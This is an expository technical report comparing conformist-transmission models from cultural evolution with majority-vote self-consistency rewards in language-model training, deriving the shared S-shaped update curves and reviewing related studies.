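# Conformist bias models applied to self-consistency rewards

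## Background: conformist learning and self-consistency rewards

Conformist bias is the tendency of people learning from others to adopt the common form of a behaviour more often than that form's share of the population would predict. Researchers in cultural evolution have modelled this bias mathematically since the 1980s. A self-consistency reward is a way to train a language model without an answer key. The model answers one question many times, a program finds the most common answer, and training makes the responses that gave this answer more likely.

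Conformist learning makes common customs more common, and self-consistency rewards do the same for a model's common answers. Under a simple idealisation of training, the probability of an answer changes from step to step by the same S-shaped rule as the share of a custom among learners who copy the majority. Researchers have published the formulas for each process, but the comparison between them is new to this report.

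### Copying and conforming

A cultural trait comes in alternative forms, known as variants. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, give the example of eating with chopsticks or with a knife and fork. The frequency of a variant, written p, is the share of the population that holds it. In the standard set-up, each member of a new generation observes a few randomly chosen adults from the previous generation, called role models, whose number is written n. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend this set-up to any number of variants. A learner with ten role models might see three with one variant, five with a second and two with a third, and must then adopt one.

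If a learner imitates one person picked at random, the chance of acquiring a variant equals the variant's frequency, so that frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) gives the example of a behaviour that 60% of people perform. Under random copying, 60% of the next generation will also perform it, and the same is true if all children copy their mothers. Under conformist copying, the figure rises to "say, 65%".

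Kunst and Mesoudi define conformity more strictly than everyday usage does, where anyone who joins a majority looks like a conformist. If a variant has a frequency of 60%, a learner who adopts it with probability 0.6 is copying without bias, and only a probability above 0.6 counts as conformity.

One simple conformist rule is to consult three role models and do what at least two of them do. If 60% of adults hold a variant, the chance that at least two of the three role models hold it is 0.648, close to the illustrative 65%.

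Henrich and Boyd explain conformist learning by treating popularity as evidence. When people's own trial and error makes the better variant somewhat more common, a newcomer who favors the common variant will usually get the better one. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that this habit would hold a population back after its environment changed, because the newly useful variant starts out rare. Henrich and Boyd responded by simulating environments that vary over both time and place, and conformity still evolved under a broad range of conditions. The same concern applies to language models, because the correct answer to a hard question can also start out rare.

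### Equilibrium, stability and basin

Under the three-role-model rule, a variant that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one generation, then to 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and 99.8%. A variant that starts at 40% falls by the same amounts, reaching 0.2% after six generations. One that starts at exactly 50% stays there, because the majority of the three role models is then equally likely to have either variant.

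An equilibrium is a frequency that reproduces itself, and this rule has three, at 0, 50% and 100%. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. 0 and 100% are stable. For example, if 1% of the population dissents from an otherwise universal variant, only 0.03% of the next generation does. The equilibrium at 50% is unstable, since a population at 51% moves toward 100%. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points that lead to it, so the basin of 100% contains every start above 50% and the basin of 0 every start below. The unstable equilibrium between the basins is called the dividing point. Fixation means that the whole population has one variant.

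*Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, contains the same example with conformity at a tenth of its full strength. The three populations start with the variant at 49%, 50% and 51%. Over 150 generations, it disappears from the first, stays at 50% in the second and reaches fixation in the third. Weak conformity therefore produces the same outcomes as full conformity, but more slowly. This example assumes infinitely large populations, but the chapter also simulates populations of 1,000 individuals who conform fully, with the variant starting at about 50%. In some of those runs everybody ends up with the variant and in others nobody does, depending on whether chance first makes it more or less common.

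### From answering method to reward

Self-consistency began as a way to get answers from a language model without training it further. A language model produces text by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another at random, so it can respond differently each time it gets the same question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most common final answer. Two responses counted as agreeing if their final answers matched, even if their reasoning differed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with this method, compared with 56.5% when it gave a single response by choosing the most likely token at each step.

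The rationale resembles the one for human conformity. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer and mistaken ones to reach different answers. They also tried giving more weight to responses that the model itself rated as more probable, but the best version of this did no better than an unweighted majority vote. Essays have no obvious majority answer, so the method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

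Later in 2022, the vote was used to select training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sampled 32 responses to each question, kept those that reached the majority answer and fine-tuned PaLM-540B on them. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20%. Two sampled responses correctly arrive at $108, while a third leaves out the appetizer and arrives at $96. The first two go into the training set because they agree, without anyone checking that $108 is right. This worked tolerably well because, as Huang and colleagues found, the majority answer was more often correct when more responses agreed on it.

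In that procedure the model votes only before training, which amounts to one generation of learners. In 2025 two groups working at the same time placed the vote inside a reinforcement-learning loop, so that the newly updated model supplies the next round of votes. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TTRL*, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did it in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where they call their version self-rewarded training. By March 2026 at least six methods used the same reward formula. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists them and describes the formula's effect as a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Whether this dynamic helps is a separate question, and the literature review in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still calls the question of when label-free training works "unsettled".

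### One step of TTRL

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model trains on the same questions it has to answer, such as the problems of a mathematics contest, without access to the answer key. Zuo and colleagues tested this on several sets of questions. On the AIME 2024 contest, one 7-billion-parameter model went from 12.9% to 40.2% correct.

Some vocabulary comes first. The policy is the thing that reinforcement learning adjusts: the probability of each possible response to a given question. Underneath the probabilities lie logits, the scores that the network computes. A function called softmax converts logits z into probabilities:

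p(a) = exp(z(a)) / [sum of exp(z(b)) over all options b]

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two options, the one with the higher logit has a probability of 73% if the difference is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

A real response contains many tokens, each drawn from its own softmax, and the probability of a final answer is the total probability of all the responses that end in it. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case in which the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Each answer then has a single logit, and the policy for a question is one softmax over those logits. Most of the mathematics requires only this simpler case.

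In a TTRL step on one question, the model first samples 64 responses, and a program extracts a final answer from each. Suppose 16 responses give 204, 11 give 112, and the other 37 are spread over many values. The most common answer wins the vote even without a majority, so 204 wins although three quarters of the responses disagree with it. If two answers tie, the published pseudo-code picks the one that appeared first, which amounts to a random choice when responses are sampled independently.

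The winner, 204, becomes the pseudo-label, which the procedure treats as if it were the correct answer. Zuo and colleagues train on only 32 of the 64 responses to save computation. Each of the 32 receives a reward, called the majority reward, of 1 if its answer is 204 and 0 otherwise.

The number of responses used for voting can therefore differ from the number used for training. Shafayat and colleagues sample 32 responses and use the same 32 for both, leaving out of the vote any response without a readable final answer. The comparison with role models uses the vote size, k, which is 64 in TTRL and 32 in self-rewarded training.

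A policy-gradient method uses rewards to update the model. It shifts the network's parameters in the direction that makes a response more likely, in proportion to a weight, and a negative weight makes the response less likely. The reward itself could serve as the weight, but the resulting steps are noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically the average reward, and use the difference, called the advantage, as the weight, so that a response becomes more likely when its reward is above average.

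TTRL takes its advantage from GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the language model itself. GRPO does without that network. It takes the average over the group of responses to the same question, and then divides by the spread of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

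Suppose that 204 is the winning answer and 8 of the 32 training responses give it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each of the 8 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other 24 has −0.58. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction f of the group that gives the winning answer. Those responses have an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), and the rest have −√(f/(1 − f)). If only a tenth of the group gives the winning answer, each of those responses has an advantage of +3. Once the whole group agrees, every reward equals the mean and the advantage is zero, so the vote no longer pushes the model toward any answer.

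GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and can add a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of it. The next time the question comes up, the model generates 64 new responses. Each update is small, with a learning rate that peaks at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over the questions in AIME 2024 and 10 over the larger MATH-500.

### Matching the terms

In this comparison, a population is one language model's distribution of answers to one question. If 204 and 112 are both answers to the same geometry problem, they compete with each other but not with answers to other questions. A model that trains on 500 questions therefore has 500 populations, each with its own variants and starting frequencies. These populations are not wholly independent, because the same parameters produce them all, but each vote counts answers to only one question.

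The match between a generation and a training step is looser, because a new generation replaces all the learners, while a real training step only slightly changes the answer probabilities. The two match exactly only for an idealised step, the copying update, which sets the probability of each answer to its probability of winning the vote.

Chance also affects training more than a large population, where thousands of learners each consult their own role models and the luck of any one sample averages out. In training, a single vote sets the direction of the whole step for its question. The S-shaped rule describes the average over many possible votes, so a single run can stray from it, especially when two answers are nearly tied.

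| Cultural evolution | Training with a majority reward |
|---|---|
| Population | One model's distribution of final answers to one question |
| Variant | One possible final answer |
| Frequency of a variant (p) | Probability that one sampled response gives that answer |
| Role models (n) | Sampled responses that vote (k) |
| Generation | Training step |
| Fixation | One answer has probability 1 |

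## The S-shaped curve of conformist transmission

Taking the majority of three role models is the extreme case of a model in which conformity can vary in strength. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) introduced this model for a trait with two variants, A and B, and many later models of conformity build on it. A single number, the conformity coefficient D, sets how far learners depart from plain copying.

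### Three role models and one coefficient

A learner observes three role models because three is the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. If all three hold A, the learner adopts A, and if none of them does, the learner adopts B. The coefficient D matters only when the role models disagree. An unbiased learner who sees two As and one B adopts A with probability 2/3, and Boyd and Richerson add D/3 to that probability. When only one role model holds A, they subtract D/3 from the unbiased probability of 1/3.

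| Role models holding A | Chance of drawing this sample | Probability of adopting A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

The middle rows have a factor of 3 because any one of the three role models can be the odd one out. To get the frequency of A in the next generation, p′, one multiplies the two entries in each row and adds up the results, as *Model 5* does in its appendix:

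p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

Collecting the terms that contain D gives

p′ = [p³ + 2p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] + D[p²(1 − p) − p(1 − p)²]

The bracket without D is p times (p + 1 − p)², which is simply p. The bracket multiplied by D has a common factor of p(1 − p), and what remains inside it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The result is a cubic:

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 sets the direction of change: positive when A is in the majority and negative when A is in the minority. The factor p(1 − p) is a third of the chance that the three role models disagree. Conformity affects only learners whose role models disagree, so the change is small when nearly everyone has the same variant.

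| Frequency now | Next generation, D = 0 | D = 0.5 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 25.8% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 93.6% | 97.2% |

When p′ is plotted against p, D = 0 gives a straight diagonal line. A positive D bends the line into an S that runs below the diagonal up to 50% and above it afterwards. At D = 1, the gap between the curve and the diagonal is widest at frequencies of about 21% and 79%, where it is nearly ten percentage points. At D = 0.5, the gap is half as large at every frequency.

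The slope at the midpoint is 1 + D/2. At full conformity (D = 1) it is 1.5, so a variant at 51% moves to about 51.5% and its lead over 50% grows by half. At both ends the slope is 1 − D, so full conformity makes the curve flat there, and a rare variant loses almost all of its share in one generation.

### What counts as conformist bias

With two variants, learners have a conformist bias if p′ is greater than p whenever p is between one half and 1. In the three-role-model version, this means D is positive.

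Before Boyd and Richerson, psychologists used "conformity" more loosely. In the 1950s Solomon Asch showed that people would abandon their own judgement in a simple visual task when a majority contradicted it. Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformity in mate choice* that most early uses of the term mean only that people adopt a behaviour more readily as it becomes more common. Plain copying already has that property. So does a population whose learners choose between two behaviours, A and B, by coin toss 40% of the time and otherwise copy someone at random. If 70% of adults hold A, 62% of these learners will adopt it, so the majority shrinks even though most learners join it.

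Anticonformity, a bias against common variants, corresponds to a negative D in the cubic. At D = −1, a learner who sees two As and one B adopts A with probability 1/3, and a variant at 70% falls to 61.6%. The coefficient cannot go below −2 (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2021, *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission*). At that limit, the learner always adopts the minority variant.

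Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it is. Boyd and Richerson discuss it in a separate chapter under the name of direct bias. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, give a simple formula for it. Each individual observes one other, always adopts the preferred variant on seeing it, and adopts the other variant only with probability q. If everybody prefers A, their formula reduces to

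p′ = p + (1 − q)p(1 − p)

The added term is never negative, so A gains at every frequency between 0 and 1, and the curve is shaped like a lower-case r. With q = 0.2, a preferred variant at 90% rises to 97.2%, the same as under full conformity. At 10%, it rises to 17.2%, whereas under full conformity it would fall to 2.8%. Only the behaviour of rare variants distinguishes the two explanations here. In language model training, an answer key acts as a content bias because it rewards the correct answer however rare it is.

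These definitions assume that variants are distinct alternatives. Political opinions can vary continuously along a spectrum, and some researchers have defined conformity for such traits as a preference for the average. If half a population is on the far left and half on the far right, the average is a centrist position that nobody holds. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, instead define conformity as a preference for clusters of common positions, and under many conditions their model fits data on human decisions better than averaging does. Final answers to a mathematics problem are numbers, but a vote between 10 and 20 never produces 15, so the definition for distinct variants is the right one for majority rewards.

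### More role models and more variants

Boyd and Richerson's general model has any number of role models, n, although many later studies kept to three. If j of the n role models hold A, the learner adopts A with probability j/n + D(j)/n, which is A's share of the sample plus an adjustment for that particular sample. The next frequency is

p′ = p + [sum over j from 0 to n of (D(j)/n) × C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)]

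where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Unanimous samples have no adjustment, so D(0) and D(n) are zero. The model also treats A and B alike. Whatever A gains when j role models hold it, B gains when j role models hold B, and therefore D(n − j) = −D(j).

For three role models, these conditions leave only D(2) free, and this is the D of the cubic. Four role models also leave one free coefficient, D(3), because a two–two tie favours neither variant, and they give the same cubic. Five role models leave two free coefficients, one for a majority of three and one for a majority of four.

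A single coefficient no longer suffices because, as Denton and colleagues pointed out in 2022, the amount by which conformity can raise the chance of adoption depends on the size of the majority. If 99 of 100 role models hold a variant, conformity can raise the chance of adopting it by at most one percentage point, from 99% to 100%. If the same coefficient had to apply to every sample, a learner who saw a majority of 70 of 100 could adopt its variant with a probability of at most 71%. A learner who always adopts the majority variant needs D(j) = n − j for a majority of j among n role models, which is 1 in the first sample and 30 in the second.

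Conformity can also give way to anticonformity as the majority grows. Denton and colleagues cite an experiment in which female fruit flies watched other females mate with males painted pink or green. When 60% of the observed females chose one colour, the watchers chose it more than 60% of the time, but when 83% did, the watchers chose it less than 83% of the time. The second result is anticonformity in Boyd and Richerson's sense, although the experimenters used a different definition and did not count it as such.

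Five role models are enough to reproduce this pattern. With D(3) = 1 and D(4) = −0.5, a variant at 60% rises to 60.5%, while one at 90% falls to 88%. The curve crosses the diagonal at about 28% and 72% as well as at 50%. Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020) analysed the model with more than three role models in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* and found such extra equilibria, and also cycles and chaos when anticonformity was strong.

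Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the comparison with majority rewards needs a version with several variants. In their 2022 paper Denton and colleagues let the adjustment depend on the whole composition of the sample, which they write as x, a list of how many role models hold each variant. The probability of adopting variant i is

x(i)/n + D(i, x)/n

Here x(i) is the number of role models with variant i, and D(i, x) is that variant's coefficient for the sample. The coefficients for one sample add up to zero, since one variant can gain only if others lose. A learner never adopts a variant that is missing from the sample, and relabelling the variants makes no difference. If the sample contains five, three and two role models with three different variants, a learner who always follows the largest group has coefficients of +5, −3 and −2.

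When there are only three role models, one coefficient is again enough, however many variants exist. If all three role models differ, the learner picks one of them at random. The frequency of variant i then changes to

p(i)′ = p(i) + D × p(i) × [p(i) − S]

where S is the sum of the squared frequencies of all the variants. Suppose that A has 40% of the population while B and C have 30% each. S is 0.34, so A grows, and at full conformity it reaches 42.4%. The two-variant cubic gets this case wrong. Anyone who lumped B and C together as "not A" would treat A as a minority at 40% and predict a fall to 35.2%. The lumping has a respectable history. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that, for the spread of an innovation such as a new fertiliser, it is enough to track who uses it and who does not. Denton and colleagues agree that this correctly predicts the loss of a rare newcomer under conformity,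 but it cannot predict which of the established variants will take over.

In Denton and colleagues' framework, a variant can gain without being the most common. To limit the number of coefficients, they suggest using one strength, d, for each kind of sample. Variants held by more than the average number of role models share a boost in proportion to their counts, and the rarer variants lose the same total amount. In one of their examples, 100 role models hold seven variants in groups of 25, 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 and 5, so the average group has about 14 members. With d = 6.5, the chance of adopting the largest group's variant rises from 25% to 27.5%, and the chance for each variant with 20 role models rises to 22%. A majority vote over the same sample would give the largest group's variant 100% and the two runners-up nothing. The general model allows both rules, but only the voting rule resembles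 the majority reward.

### The exponent form

Another common formula leaves out the role models and describes the curve directly:

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The exponent a sets the strength of conformity. Kunst and Mesoudi use this form with a different letter, treating an exponent of 1 as unbiased copying and 2 as moderately strong conformity. At a = 2, a variant at 60% rises to 69%. Exponents between 0 and 1 give anticonformity. With several variants, each variant's new frequency is its old frequency raised to the power a, divided by the sum of all the old frequencies raised to the power a.

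The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the ratio of p to 1 − p. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels the denominator:

p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)]^a

Each generation raises the odds to the power a, so odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4 when a = 2. This multiplies the log-odds by a. For a language model that chooses between two single-token answers, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so an exponent of 2 doubles that difference.

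The curve's slope at one half equals a because the update multiplies the log-odds by a. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to p is 1/[p(1 − p)], which equals 4 at p = 0.5, so a small lead of e above one half corresponds to log-odds of about 4e. The update multiplies this by a to give 4ae, and converting back to a frequency divides by four, so the new lead is about ae.

The cubic has a slope of 1 + D/2 at the same point, so the two measures of conformity match there when a = 1 + D/2. Full conformity with three role models therefore corresponds to an exponent of 1.5. With these values, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere. Starting from 70%, for example, the cubic gives 78.4% and the exponent form 78.1%. The relative difference is larger for rare variants. One generation takes a variant from 1% to 0.03% under the cubic and to 0.1% under the exponent form.

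The exponent allows a wider range of curves than Boyd and Richerson's cubic. Nöbel and colleagues object that the cubic covers only a small part of the possible conformist curves, and its slope at one half cannot exceed 1.5. The exponent has no upper limit, so it can model learners who observe many role models and respond sharply to a small lead. It also requires no assumption about how many individuals a learner has observed, which researchers often do not know. Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, estimated an exponent for wild primates and found it slightly below 1 on average, which indicates mild anticonformity.

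Neither formula allows for mistakes, so a unanimous population stays unanimous. Real animals sometimes depart from a behaviour that all the others share. Nöbel and colleagues therefore propose a logistic curve with an added error rate.

### Does an S-shaped curve prove conformity?

Field researchers rarely observe a learning rule directly. They record how often animals or people adopt a behaviour depending on how common it is, and they have often taken an S-shaped curve as evidence of conformist bias. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) used simulations to test that inference in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*.

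Acerbi and colleagues ran ten learning rules 1,000 times each. Each run began with 100 individuals randomly assigned one of two variants, so both variants started near 50%. The individuals took turns meeting a demonstrator and either copying it or not, for 100 rounds or until one variant had taken over. The researchers then plotted the probability of copying a variant against its frequency and compared the fit of an S-curve with that of a straight line.

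Both rules with built-in conformity produced the S-curve, which was more pronounced when learners copied the majority of 33 individuals instead of 3. Plain copying produced a straight line, as expected. But two rules without conformity also produced results that fitted an S-curve better than a line. In one, everybody preferred the same variant, always copied it, and copied the alternative less often, for example 20% of the time. In the other, everybody copied at random but only from a fixed group of five demonstrators. Small groups tend to be more uniform than large ones, so a variant that is common in the population is often even more common among the five. Acerbi and colleagues went on to question whether there was strong evidence for conformist transmission at all.

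Smaldino and colleagues reran the simulations with the original code but started runs at frequencies from 0 to 100%, and the S-curve from variant preference disappeared. They attributed the curve to the way Acerbi and colleagues had pooled their runs. Each of those runs had begun near 50% and the preferred variant had then spread, so observations of A above 50% came almost entirely from runs in which everyone preferred A, and observations below 50% came from runs in which everyone preferred B. The observations from each set of runs lay on a straight line, but the two lines had different slopes, and joining them at the middle produced a rough S.

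Records of model training could be misread in the same way. Suppose a model trains with an ordinary answer key on many two-option questions, all of which start near 50%. Option A will rise on the questions where it is correct and fall on the others. A researcher who pooled the records would see A gain above 50% and lose below it, although no vote had taken place. Developers who use a majority reward write the rule themselves, so nobody needs to infer it from a curve. But a test of whether training follows the predicted curve should track which answer is correct and include questions where that answer starts out rare.

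The S-curve produced with five demonstrators persisted when the starting conditions changed, but it became r-shaped when the variant was always rare at first. Smaldino and colleagues considered it a minor threat to inferring conformity from an S-shaped curve, since it appeared only in populations of up to 100 with no more than five demonstrators. Field researchers should be able to notice if a whole population is copying a few leaders. Smaldino and colleagues concluded that conformity remains a highly probable cause of an S-shaped curve, but did not claim that it is the only possible one.

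In *Reply to 'Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission'*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) accepted the explanation of the pooled runs but denied that the set-up was unrealistic. Some experiments do pool groups, and some test for conformity after most individuals have acquired a variant. Small groups with a few influential members are not unusual either. The two sides agreed on most of what the simulations produce but disagreed about how closely real studies resemble them.

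The reply also challenged a study in which Lucy Aplin, a co-author of the critique, had trained wild great tits to open a puzzle box by sliding its door left or right. Plain copying can look S-shaped if researchers measure a behaviour's frequency over a long enough history, and Smaldino and colleagues had found that this requires a window of more than about 2,000 observations. The reply multiplied 367 birds by an average of six observations each and concluded that the great tit study exceeded this threshold. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2019), *Author Correction*, withdrew the argument because the relevant number was the six observations per bird, far below 2,000. The correction maintained that the reply's conclusions were unaffected, and the reply's points about variant preference and small groups of demonstrators do still stand after the withdrawal.

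Researchers can fit several learning rules to the same data instead of relying on the shape of one curve. Denton and colleagues cite a study of swamp sparrows that did this with the distribution of syllables in the birds' songs. Conformist bias fitted the data better than either content bias or copying from selected demonstrators.

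## Deriving the same curve from a majority reward

Suppose a model gives only two final answers to a question, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the majority answer is taken from three sampled responses. How far p then moves depends on the update rule. One option is the idealised copying update. Another is the replicator update, which increases an answer's probability in proportion to its current probability and to its reward above the average. A third is the softmax gradient update, which takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on the logits.

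All of these updates move p away from one half. With three votes, the copying and replicator updates follow Boyd and Richerson's cubic exactly, while the gradient update follows a flatter curve that crosses the diagonal at the same points. The gradient formulas come from papers published in 2026, and their match with the cultural model is new in this report.

### Copying the winner

A wins a vote of three if all three responses give A, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Under the copying update, the sum is the new frequency:

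p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = 3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is the conformist cubic with D = 1, which *Model 5* describes as perfect conformity. The match is exact because both calculations take the majority of three independent draws from a distribution in which A has frequency p, whether the draws are role models or sampled responses.

A developer could carry out this update by holding 1,000 separate majority votes on the same question, each with three of the model's answers, and fine-tuning the model on the winners. If the model started out giving A 60% of the time, A would win about 648 votes. Fine-tuning fits a model to the proportions in its training data, so a model that fitted the winners perfectly would give A about 64.8% of the time.

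Huang and colleagues' 2022 procedure, which fine-tunes a model on majority answers, approximates this. They held one vote per question, so the training data contained a single winning answer for each question, and a model that fit the data perfectly would give that answer 100% of the time. In that case, the copying update describes an average over questions. If 1,000 questions started with A at 60% and three responses voted on each, A would rise to 100% on about 648 of them and B on the other 352. Real fine-tuning does not fit the data perfectly, and training on one question also affects the others.

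Later methods mostly use reinforcement learning instead. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on four visual mathematics benchmarks. Fine-tuning on majority answers raised its average score from 49.5% to 50.0%, while reinforcement learning with a majority reward raised it to 53.2%. The two procedures differed in more than the update rule, so the gap does not isolate the rule's effect.

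### From winners to rewards

A majority reward only favours responses that match the winning answer, rather than making the model adopt that answer outright, so we need to work out how often a response with a given answer earns the reward.

Take one response that gives A. It earns the reward unless both of the other responses give B, which happens with probability (1 − p)². By the same reasoning, a response that gives B earns the reward unless both of the others give A. The expected rewards are

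r(A) = 1 − (1 − p)²

r(B) = 1 − p²

and the difference between them is

r(A) − r(B) = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

If 60% of responses give answer A, a response with A receives the reward 84% of the time and a response with B 64%. Even a response with the minority answer usually receives the reward, because it counts toward the majority for its own answer. Only the 20-point gap affects the direction of training.

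The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, where a type's share of a population grows if its fitness is above the average. Here the reward is the fitness. The average reward is p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B), so A exceeds it by (1 − p)[r(A) − r(B)], and the change in frequency is

p × [r(A) − average] = p(1 − p)[r(A) − r(B)] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is the same cubic as before. When A's share is 60%, the average reward is 0.76 and A's reward is 0.08 higher. A's share therefore rises by 0.6 × 0.08, or 4.8 percentage points, the same as under copying.

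Training normally takes smaller steps. With a step size η, the change becomes ηp(1 − p)(2p − 1), so η takes the place of the conformity coefficient D. A developer who halves this learning rate therefore halves the conformist change per generation at any given p.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the replicator update from training in which each new policy maximises the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η × advantage) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For small η, this is the replicator update. GRPO's optional penalty is different because it penalises moving away from a fixed reference model instead of the current policy.

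Such a step adds η(2p − 1) to the log-odds of A, whereas the exponent form of conformity multiplies the log-odds by a. When p is near one half, 2p − 1 is about half the log-odds, so the step multiplies them by about 1 + η/2, which matches the earlier rule a = 1 + D/2. When p is far from one half, the two updates differ because the step never adds more than η, while the exponent form still multiplies the log-odds by a.

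*PowerFlow* (2026) uses the exponent form as an explicit training target. It raises the original probability of each whole response to a power and rescales the results, with a correction for length. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, powers of 2, 4 and 6 gave average scores of 34.1, 34.3 and 33.6 on reasoning benchmarks. The difference between 2 and 4 is smaller than the standard error. Because the target depends on the original model, sharpening stops once the distribution reaches the target, whereas a majority reward starts each new step from the latest frequencies.

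A replicator equation can also determine the pseudo-label. In *CoRE* (2026), the sampled responses start with equal weights, responses with the same answer support one another, and the weights evolve until one group of responses dominates. If there are two answers and the strength of support φ is the same within each group, the total weight s of one answer changes at the rate φs(1 − s)(2s − 1). With more answers, the rate for answer i is φs(i)[s(i) − S], where S is the sum of the squared answer weights. This matches Denton and colleagues' formula for several variants and three role models. However, CoRE uses the equation to select the consensus answer, not to describe how the model's answer frequencies change during training.

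### The gradient on the logits

Ordinary training changes the probabilities by changing the logits. Let z be A's logit minus B's, which is also the log-odds of A. As z increases, the log-probability of A rises at the rate 1 − p and that of B falls at the rate p. A policy gradient weights each of these rates by the reward.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average step for a single question as the starting point for a theory of many questions. A response gives A with probability p and then pushes z up by r(A)(1 − p) on average. It gives B with probability 1 − p and then pushes z down by r(B)p on average. Together,

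average change in z = p(1 − p)[r(A) − r(B)] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The cubic appears once more, but now it is the change in the logit. Near any value of p, a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so for small steps

change in p = p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

Ding's drift is Boyd and Richerson's cubic multiplied by an extra factor, p(1 − p), so gradient training is not conformist transmission with D equal to the learning rate. The factor falls from a quarter when the answers are tied to about a hundredth when one of them has 99%, so no single learning rate can make up for it. At 60%, the gradient update moves A by 1.2 points per unit of learning rate, compared with 4.8 under the replicator update. A leading answer gains fastest at 72% under the gradient update, compared with 79% under the cubic.

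If each answer has a separate logit, as with the single-token answers that Hwang and colleagues study, the gap between the logits changes twice as fast, which only doubles the effective learning rate.

Rad and colleagues obtain the same squared factor for any reward that depends on which of two classes a response belongs to. They study imperfect checkers of correct and incorrect solutions, using J for the chance that the checker accepts a correct solution minus the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. Correct solutions spread if J is positive and die out if it is negative. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted. This supports the direction of the gradient formula in a real language model but does not test the squared factor.

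A majority vote is also an imperfect checker. Suppose A is correct. With three votes, the vote accepts a response with A with probability r(A) and one with B with probability r(B), so J = r(A) − r(B) = 2p − 1. A faulty test suite's J can stay the same throughout training, but a vote's J depends on the model's current answers and changes sign at p = 50%. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, the same reward therefore produces opposite outcomes depending on where training starts.

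Their analysis also covers answers that a model can reach through many different responses. In the simplest version, every response has its own logit, and the change in p is also multiplied by the probability that two random responses with answer A are identical plus the same probability for answer B. If each answer has 100 equally likely responses, this sum is 0.02, compared with 2 when each answer has only one response, so the answer frequencies change 100 times more slowly. The slowdown should be much smaller in real models, because they share parameters between similar responses.

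The factor is never negative, so it cannot reverse the direction. But it adds a second rich-get-richer effect, in which the most common line of reasoning among responses with the rewarded answer gains on the others. The replicator update lacks this effect because it multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same answer by the same number.

### Baselines and GRPO

The gradient calculation so far uses the raw reward as the weight, a method known as REINFORCE. Ding finds that with three votes, the curve keeps the same shape if we subtract the group average, and also if we then divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, although the signal comes from entirely different groups.

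Under REINFORCE, a unanimous group still teaches the model something, since all three responses earn 1. Groups that all give A push z up by 1 − p, groups that all give B push it down by p, and the average over both is

p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

That is the whole drift, because the contributions from groups that split two to one cancel. They are +2p²(1 − p)² when A wins and −2p²(1 − p)² when B wins.

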